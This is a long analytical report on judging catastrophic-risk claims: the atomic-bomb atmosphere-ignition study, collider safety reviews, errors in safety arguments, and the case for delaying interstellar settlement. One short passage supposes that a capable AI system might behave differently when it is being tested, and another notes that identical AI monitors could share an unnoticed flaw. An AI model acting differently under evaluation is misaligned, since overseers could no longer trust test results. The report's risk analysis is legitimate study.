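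Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to only about a factor of two at 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). A bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because energy escapes too easily from a smaller one. Even if all of a fission bomb's energy went into the air, this would take about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A hydrogen bomb would heat air more efficiently, but in such a large ball the radiation would pick up extra energy from the electrons on its way out and cool the air faster.

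The physicists still mentioned a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in either the air or the oceans. The oceans would need twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

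This study does not contain the probability of three in a million that people often connect with it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) traces the number to a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly told her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no basis in LA-602 for deriving a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

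Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent thinks he probably said it. If so, a leading scientist considered a risk of about three in a million barely acceptable in wartime, though the real risk was zero. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the first test would end all life on Earth.

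### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was the first collider built for heavy nuclei. It collided gold nuclei at almost the speed of light, and *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reviews a quarter century of discoveries there. In 1999, shortly before the collider started up, people asked whether it might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned another speculative possibility, strangelets, and questions about safety then multiplied in the press. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review three possible disasters.

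Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. A high-energy collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter with many "strange" quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. A microscopic black hole would be dangerous if it stayed inside the Earth and kept absorbing matter instead of evaporating.

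Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory. Gravity in a RHIC collision would be about $10^{22}$ times too weak to form a black hole. A strangelet disaster would require four unlikely things to be true at once: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers thought it especially implausible that the collider could make strangelets, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

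### The cosmic-ray argument

Theories of strange matter are incomplete, so physicists also looked for evidence that depended on them less. Nature already runs similar experiments, because fast particles from space constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made this argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva:

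1. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of at least $10^{17}$ electronvolts hits a stationary target at least as violently as two LHC protons hit each other.
2. More than $3\times10^{22}$ such rays have struck the Earth in 4.5 billion years. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expects about $10^{17}$ collisions in its lifetime, so nature has completed about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
3. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and the visible universe has about $10^{22}$ stars of similar size. Altogether, nature has completed about $10^{31}$ LHC programmes.
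4. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars still exist, so such collisions cannot be dangerous.

The argument is strongest for vacuum decay, because a bubble that formed almost anywhere in the observable past would have reached the Earth by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and found about $10^{47}$ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's. RHIC was planned to produce $2\times10^{11}$, so its chance of causing vacuum decay is at most about $2\times10^{-36}$. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold raises this limit to $2\times10^{-26}$.

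The Earth's survival under cosmic rays doesn't prove that slow black holes or strangelets would be harmless. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it creates keeps moving fast. A small neutral black hole could fly straight through the Earth, and a fast strangelet could break up in further collisions. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle might be almost at rest and stay in the Earth.

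To close this gap for black holes, Ellis and colleagues studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, electrically neutral black holes. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions. If spacetime has seven or more dimensions, a trapped black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth. If it has five or six, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars long before they reached their observed ages. These stars still exist, so either no such black holes form or they do no damage.

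For strangelets, the best natural target is the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to protect it. But the strength of the evidence depends on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. The table combines the collision counts from Jaffe and colleagues' review with the limits that Kent took from it.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Highest risk allowed over ten years of RHIC |
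|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | $10^{28}$ | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron, at the same energy | $10^{23}$ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | $2\times10^{22}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | $2\times10^{17}$ | No useful limit |

(The last entry assumes that the limit weakens in proportion to the number of collisions, as it does in the other rows.)

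The closest match to the actual experiment gives no assurance of safety by itself. Even the stated limits are fairly weak, because the Moon would still have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving at those levels of risk. Requiring 95 percent confidence would triple each limit.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) used evidence from stars instead. When two cosmic rays collide in open space, they can produce a slow strangelet, much as a collider could. It would eventually drift into a newly forming star and make it explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 1 in 50 million. But Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that this limit would not apply if a strangelet lived long enough to start consuming the Earth but decayed before it could reach a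 star.

### Why survival can mislead

The Earth's long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction. Even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would find that their own region had survived for billions of years. RHIC's quarter century without a disaster has the same weakness, since nobody would have survived to observe one.

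Their first remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars are over ten billion years old. The destruction of white dwarfs would not have killed anyone on Earth either, so the argument about black holes still largely holds after this correction.

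Vacuum decay needs different evidence, because we would see its bubble only at the moment it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom based their estimate on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural disasters are at least a thousand times as frequent as any that accelerators would cause, which puts the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ a year.

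Tegmark and Bostrom at first used the Earth's age to limit the rate of other disasters too. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* showed that this was a mistake. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so the date a planet formed isn't evidence of how common such disasters are. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the argument only for vacuum decay and thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. On Jaffe and colleagues' more cautious assumptions it falls to ten, which would raise the limit to $10^{-10}$ a year.

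### How low is low enough?

All these limits are small, but people refuse to accept many small risks. Kent measures risk by expected deaths, which are the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 1 in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest limit from the Moon allows 60,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable, because people are generally averse to risk.

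He derives a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste. The rules are meant to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million a year, in cases where an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the acceptable probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is about $10^{-15}$ a year. Counting future lives lowers it further. If ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there are $10^{17}$ lives and the limit is $10^{-22}$ a year.

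The reviewers had not worked to any such standard. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit allows, RHIC would be expected to destroy the Earth about once in that time. In the first draft of the RHIC review, Jaffe and colleagues described a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it and stopped offering any opinion on what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first draft.

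One reply Kent considers is the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about $10^{-9}$ a year. He rejects it because existing dangers do not entitle anyone to add avoidable ones. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of old age. He takes more seriously the objection that his limits leave out the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. But that would be a case for accepting the risk, and the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible.

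The acceptable risk also depends on what would be lost by waiting. In the simplest timing model, humanity could accept a launch risk of about 1 percent because success would end the background hazard. A collider would end no such hazard, and postponing it would sacrifice money and knowledge but hardly any lives, so there is no reason to accept a risk close to 1 percent. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. This is far stricter than the timing model's 1 percent but a hundred million times looser than Kent's yearly limit of $10^{-15}$.

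### Errors in the argument itself

Suppose that a careful report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let $p$ be the report's estimate, $f$ the chance that its argument is flawed, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The full probability is

$$P=(1-f)\,p+f\,q$$

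In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

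Physicists have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In March 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, two to four times their estimate. They had ignored lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. An equally large error in the reaction rate would have eliminated LA-602's narrowest margin. However, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already exaggerated that rate, and no real bomb could reach the temperature in question.

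The collider reviews had flaws too. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument from survival. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, an LHC reviewer, once put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody could be nearly that confident in the argument behind the number.

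The formula's weak point is that somebody has to guess the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was still tiny. If the guess in the example fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the total would return to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues reply that such a low guess needs its own argument. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that its safety case was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they think it overconfident to assume this without good reason. They conclude that the 2008 safety report should not be treated as final.

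This reasoning need not forbid everything that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. There is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as letting go. Conditional delay would therefore apply only after somebody had described how a technology could cause a catastrophe, which gives it part of the plausibility threshold it needs.

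Several independent arguments for safety provide much more protection than one. There are three arguments against dangerous black holes at the LHC. The black holes should evaporate. They should also carry a charge, which would have trapped any produced in nature inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. Even if both claims are wrong, dense stars have survived. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But they are unlikely to be fully independent. Kent warns that the limits from astronomy also depend on theory, so one wrong idea about physics could weaken several arguments together.

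An assessment is unlikely to meet a limit of $10^{-15}$ once possible errors in the argument are counted, so a release condition set at that level would probably amount to a ban. A more practical condition would set the limit before the assessment begins and require separate teams to repeat the calculations. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to prove the experiment dangerous. Kent wants people with no stake in the result to take part, whereas CERN commissioned the 2008 review and employed four of its five authors. The review included a small element of staged adoption, since the first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei at the LHC would be enough to test the furnace comparison behind the strangelet argument.

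### Why other technologies are harder to assess

Physicists could assess these experiments because they knew most of the relevant laws and each possible disaster required a specific mechanism that they could examine. Collisions comparable to those in the colliders had also happened naturally, in places where a disaster would have been visible. A more powerful machine needs a new calculation, but the same methods apply. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and ruled out stable charged black holes.

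Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not cover disasters that become possible only through new technology, such as engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Cosmic rays also do not show whether a civilisation spread across many stars could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at energies nature never reaches. Engineers can calculate an interstellar probe's speed and fuel needs, but no physical law predicts how distant settlements would treat one another.

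The risk from superintelligence is even harder to calculate. No established theory predicts from a system's design what it will try to do, and there is no natural record of superintelligences that left their surroundings unharmed. The nearest precedent is the arrival of humans, which harmed many other species. A capable AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested, which strangelets would not. Without such a theory or record, a claim that the risk is one in a billion would have almost no support, and even a claim that it is 1 percent would have to rest on other kinds of evidence.

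## Theoretical analysis of interstellar expansion

Nobody has settled another star system, and nothing in nature resembles such a settlement closely enough to serve as a test. The case for delaying interstellar expansion therefore rests on theoretical arguments about what independent settlements might do, on purpose or by accident, over very long periods. These arguments help identify what would have to be true for expansion to be safe, but the probabilities in them are guesses.

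### Why settlement could be irreversible

A settlement that can build starships can found further settlements, which can do the same. The expansion can then continue without Earth's help, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to reach every ship and shipyard.

Distance makes it close to impossible for Earth to enforce agreements with settlers in other star systems. In the science magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres gave the example of Gliese 581 d, a possible planet 20.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth. If the settlers later broke an agreement, Earth would find out 20 years afterwards, and its reply would take another 20 years to arrive, when the people responsible might already be dead.

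Settlers would develop their own laws, languages and perhaps bodies, and have less and less reason to obey Earth. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and that before then people might want to work out some things that should be true for all their descendants.

How much control is lost depends on the scale of expansion. Ćirković notes in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, a trivial delay. Signals between nearby stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. They take millennia or longer only across the galaxy or between galaxies. A base on Mars would therefore stay within reach of governments on Earth, unlike a base near another star.

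### How little a launch would take

No rule would be necessary if interstellar expansion required so many resources that no one would attempt it for thousands of years. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

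The energy for the expansion would come from the Sun. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet and turn its material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power further mining, so the work would speed up. If each batch of material took five years to process and put in place, the machines would dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

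Fixed launchers would then fire the probes straight at their targets. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. At the highest speed, Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy, since a collision with a speck of dust could destroy one. The launch times in the table hold only if all the power from the collectors goes into the launch.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
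|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 30-gram replicator is the most doubtful part of the design. One of its precedents is an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a tree, but an acorn grows in soil on a living planet. The last column uses a far more cautious figure from a detailed 1980 design for a self-replicating probe. With that figure, the launch still takes only thousands of years, a very short time compared with the age of a galaxy.

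A single slow probe would need almost no energy by comparison. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 12.5 gigawatt-hours for a probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light, about what a large power station produces in half a day. That figure implies a probe mass of about 10 kilograms.

Restrictions on interstellar expansion would be harder to enforce against small probes than against gigantic projects. Dismantling Mercury would take decades and be visible to everyone, so other countries would have time to object. A small probe could leave unnoticed and, if it could copy itself, dismantle a planet at its destination. A rule that covered only gigantic projects would miss the launch of such a probe, which could start the same process.

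Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect the first interstellar mission around 2248, with a one-in-four chance that it leaves by 2116. If superintelligence arrives much sooner and speeds up engineering, the mission could leave far earlier than they expect.

### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

A common argument for settling space is that it protects humanity against local disasters. If an asteroid or a nuclear war destroyed one planet, people elsewhere would survive and could resettle it. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers disasters that settling space does not protect against, because they spread by themselves and need to start only once, anywhere. Examples are vacuum decay and machines that copy themselves and destroy any civilisation they find.

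Suppose that $N$ star systems act independently and that each has a probability $p$ per century of starting such a disaster. The formula for the unilateralist's curse, extended over $T$ centuries, gives the chance that at least one does so:

$$P=1-(1-p)^{N\cdot T}$$

If each of a billion star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of ending humanity's future, the chance that this happens within 1,000 centuries is 63 percent. With only one such system, the risk over that time would be one in a billion. To keep the combined risk from all the systems to 1 percent over the same period, each system's chance would have to be below one in 100 trillion per century.

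In a comment on the essay, Ord combined this danger with the protection that spreading out provides. In his model, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so humanity ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk per century falls from 10 percent with one planet to 1 percent with two and about seven in a million with six, then rises to 63 percent with a million. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the model shows that a few settlements can make humanity safer, but a great many make it less safe.

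The argument needs at least one danger that is real and that nobody can stop. Stone gave personal estimates for ten candidates.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would then end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
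| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

If the ten rows were independent, they would imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one danger is both real and lethal. Stone seems to think the chance is lower. In 2026 Stone put the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the day. The 10 percent entries for speculative physics are placeholders, and Stone said a conservative figure for them would be closer to 1 percent.

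The entry for vacuum decay is also disputed. A commenter pointed out that the 50 percent figure came from a survey question about whether the decay is possible in principle, and that respondents gave a much lower chance that any technology could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics permits. That claim is too strong, as the commenter's counterexample shows. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a black hole of $10^{100}$ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about $10^{53}$ kilograms.

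### What the formula assumes

The formula's results depend heavily on the assumptions that $p$ is the same in every century and that the systems are independent of one another.

If the risk from each system fell by 1 percent every century, the total risk from the billion systems in the example would be 9.5 percent, however long they lasted. If it fell by 10 percent every century, the total would be about 1 percent. As in Ord's calculation for humanity as a whole, catastrophe is far from certain if the risk keeps shrinking this fast, but in this example every settlement would have to keep reducing its own risk.

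The systems also share the same laws of physics. If no technology can trigger vacuum decay, none of a billion settlements can trigger it. The 63 percent applies only if the danger exists. Stone puts the chance that it does at 20 to 70 percent, which makes the total risk between 13 and 44 percent. That is still a terrible risk, but physicists might reduce it by research alone, before anyone leaves.

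The average risk per system does not show where the danger comes from. A billion systems that each pose a one-in-a-trillion risk per century are together as dangerous as one reckless system that poses a 0.1 percent risk while the rest are perfectly safe. In the second case, making the typical settlement safer would hardly help, and an effective safeguard would have to reach the reckless system.

Dispersal protects better than the formula implies if a disaster spreads slowly or leaves survivors. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that keeping copies of everything valuable in many places under the same government would make most physical damage temporary. Stone agreed about local damage but saw no defence against vacuum decay, which would destroy the copies too.

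The expansion of the universe could eventually cut some settlements off from one another completely. Probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would not lose contact because of their speed alone. If two probes leave home in opposite directions, each at 70 percent of the speed of light, they separate at 94 percent of it as measured from either probe, and a signal can still pass between them. One reader thought such probes would be cut off immediately, but this wrongly assumed that their speeds would add up to nearly twice the speed of light.

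Distance does protect settlements that are much farther apart. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider could reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light-years away. Two settlements at opposite ends of that range would be farther apart than light leaving today could ever travel, so neither could harm the other. But this would not protect systems within the same galaxy from one another, and the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, far more than the example requires.

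### War between settlements

Stone's argument works even if every settlement means well, because an accident would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Torres (2018), drawing on Thomas Hobbes, argues that settlements would also have reasons to fight. Hobbes's idea is that people without a common government fear one another and arm themselves even when they would prefer peace. Settlers who had become different species, with different minds and languages, would find it especially hard to tell whether others were preparing to defend themselves or to attack.

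Governments and deterrence limit this danger on Earth, but Torres expects both to fail in space. A court or police force that takes decades to respond is of little use. Deterrence requires a victim to survive long enough to strike back and to know who attacked, which would be difficult with billions of possible attackers. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that every second of delay is "immensely desirable" and that a longer delay is always better. The proposal is in practice a ban because it sets no condition for ending the delay.

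In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly argues that humanity should hold off expanding into space for at least the next few centuries, and possibly forever. One of his concerns is biological warfare, because a pathogen that kills all humans also kills whoever released it, but this restraint disappears once the two sides belong to different species. *Dark Skies Book Review* objects that the possibility is not really new, given the effects of smallpox in the Americas, and that the danger depends more on how quickly people develop defences.

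In reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that an invading fleet would face defenders with far better information and supplies, who could destroy whatever it came to steal. Invaders would also have little reason to come, since billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. He considers a weapon that destroys galaxies unreasonable speculation. To scatter the Milky Way's stars, it would have to release about $6\times10^{50}$ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and the scattering would take tens of millions of years.

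*Thomas Hobbes in Space* gives a simpler reason to doubt that interstellar expansion would increase conflict. People fight over scarce resources with rivals who can reach them, and settlers have little reason to care what happens 200 light-years away. By that reasoning, a crowded Earth is more dangerous than widely separated settlements.

These replies seem convincing about wars of conquest. They are less so about an attacker who wants to destroy rather than conquer and has a weapon that spreads by itself, because such a weapon would not need to supply the energy to scatter a galaxy. Stone's argument already depends on whether such weapons are possible. The threat of war makes their use more likely, but it adds little to the case for delay if they cannot exist.

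Ćirković also finds the argument repugnant. If diversity leads to war, it would do so on Earth too, where enemies are much closer, and governments would have the same reason to suppress it there. This counts against keeping humanity uniform, but temporarily banning starship launches does not require uniformity. People who stayed in the solar system could still become as different from each other as they liked.

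### Rules that travel with the settlers

If a disaster can start anywhere, the obvious remedy is a system of government that goes everywhere. Stone sets six requirements for it. The system would have to:

1. spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them;
2. be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid;
3. know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale;
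4. observe all activity that might lead to one;
5. have the power to stop it; and
6. find emerging alien civilisations and either include them or work with them.

Stone says that the third, fourth and fifth requirements practically describe God, and suspects that people would need a superintelligence to meet them. The second requirement would make the system itself a radical technology, like Bostrom's worldwide surveillance.

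Several readers thought the problem was easier than this. One proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce a short list of laws. The settled star systems would then no longer be independent, and the formula would not apply in its simple form. But if every monitor ran the same software, a flaw that nobody noticed before departure could appear in a billion places.

In 2026 Stone returned to the problem and stopped looking for a single solution. In this newer version, disaster becomes likely only if the actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant, so removing any one of these properties would make it unlikely.

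Limiting power could mean capping how many stars any one civilisation may control, so that none has enough energy to start a disaster. A central enforcer with more stars than anyone else could uphold the cap, but this would risk tyranny. The civilisations could also enforce the cap on each other, but a few could break it by pooling their resources. Neither method would stop a danger that needs little energy, such as a small self-replicating machine.

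Expansion for the sake of abundance is easier to limit. Machines could collect energy from other stars without independent people or minds living there, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Both options would preserve much of the value of expansion for someone who mainly wants the resources, but very little for someone who wants freedom. Ord had suggested both earlier, along with settlements that choose to live with simple technology.

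Divergence might resolve itself if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, since they would then probably agree not to run experiments that could destroy everything. Stone calls this perhaps the strongest reason to be less alarmed, and notes that they need not agree on anything else. The agreement would still have to be almost universal, since a single exception is enough to cause the disaster. Moral disagreement on Earth gives little reason to expect that.

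Stone declined to choose among these plans and thought any plan made today would probably be bad. On this view, the most practical work for now is making AI safe.

### Delay to prevent suffering

For some authors, humanity's survival is not the main concern. Peppiatt (2026), in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues that settlers could spread factory farming, oppressive governments and suffering digital minds across many star systems. The book's central argument holds that nobody should take a step now if it meets four conditions:

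- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic harm;
- people cannot yet reliably prevent that harm; and
- they could take the step later without losing comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that starting interstellar expansion meets all four conditions, and would delay it until people have demonstrated robust constraints against suffering, though this condition for ending the delay is vague. Peppiatt counts a risk as non-negligible if its probability is reliably above zero, which is true of almost any large undertaking. The argument therefore depends mostly on expansion being irreversible and on how little is lost by waiting. The second point is well supported, because only a tiny share of galaxies is lost each year.

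Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, also expects space settlement to multiply suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to new planets. But because many people care deeply about settling space, he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. That bargain might be easier to reach than a delay, but it would need the same evidence that the safeguards work.

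Waiting helps only if better-informed people make the eventual decision. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that most expected future suffering comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would use the extra time badly. The option to decide later is then worth less than it seems. A delay would have to preserve decent institutions as well as prevent interstellar launches.

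### Where the point of no return lies

The first launch may not make interstellar expansion irreversible, because faster ships could catch up later. A ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light takes 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. A ship fifty times as fast could leave 980 years later and arrive at the same time. Stone expects that later missions could catch up with early settlers and invite them to accept common rules, though the invitation would resemble a threat.

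The faster a ship travels, the less time there is to recall it. A journey of ten light-years takes 20 years at half the speed of light, and a recall signal sent from Earth within the first ten years would reach the destination before the ship. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the signal would have to leave within about 37 days of launch. Even a signal that arrived in time would work only if the ship acted on it.

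Whether an interstellar mission starts an irreversible expansion depends more on what the ship carries than on its speed. A probe that takes photographs and cannot copy itself does not start one, however fast it travels. The irreversible steps Peppiatt lists are sending self-replicating probes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and seeding distant planets with microbes. Peppiatt leaves out settlement within the solar system, thinking that governments may be able to control it more reliably.

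The delay rule is best applied to the departure of anything that could reproduce or found a settlement outside the solar system. A slow ship might prove recoverable, but relying on this means betting that future people will have faster ships and agree to send them.

### Proposals for delay and possible release conditions

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill details the limits he favours on settling space and claiming its resources. One of his reasons is that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that seized resources inside the solar system could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance without fighting anyone.

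The restrictions could be bans, a requirement for multilateral approval, or informal norms. Some could take effect only once AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly or the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easier to agree to limits that do not affect them yet. These triggers determine only when a delay begins, so someone would still have to specify when it ends.

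MacAskill's most specific idea is to add a clause to any new space law or treaty. The clause would either require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system and for any claim to resources there, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks it might meet little resistance. The difficulty is getting anyone to discuss it seriously, presumably because officials consider rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

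Existing law leaves most questions about interstellar expansion open. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and makes governments responsible for supervising their companies in space. It has no rule about self-replicating probes and no procedure for approving missions that leave the solar system. Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends building international support for a reading of the treaty that would guard against anyone taking control of resources without formally claiming them.

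A delay could also end because waiting no longer helps, most obviously if somebody else were about to expand first. Ćirković suggests that aliens could take over whatever humanity left alone and might treat it worse. But Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. There is no sign that any did, so expanding civilisations are probably rare or far away, although quiet probes could have escaped notice.

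Showing that the risk is low would require evidence about physics and about how well replicators can be controlled. Further work in particle physics may establish whether vacuum decay is possible, and engineers could test how reliably a replicator copies its own restrictions. Neither would rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a condition that required a complete list of dangers could never be met. Stone assumes that the list of ten contains fewer than half of the dangers that exist.

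Staged adoption avoids part of this problem. Probes that cannot reproduce could go first. Replicators could then work inside the solar system for a century or more while independent teams tried to make their monitors fail. During this trial, the monitors would be cut off from Earth for years at a time to imitate communication delays between stars. A monitoring system that passed could accompany a few settlements before anyone allowed thousands. By the formula, ten settlements at the earlier rate of one in a trillion would carry a risk of one in 100 million over 1,000 centuries, provided they could not found others without permission.

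## Historical cases of restraint and step-by-step introduction

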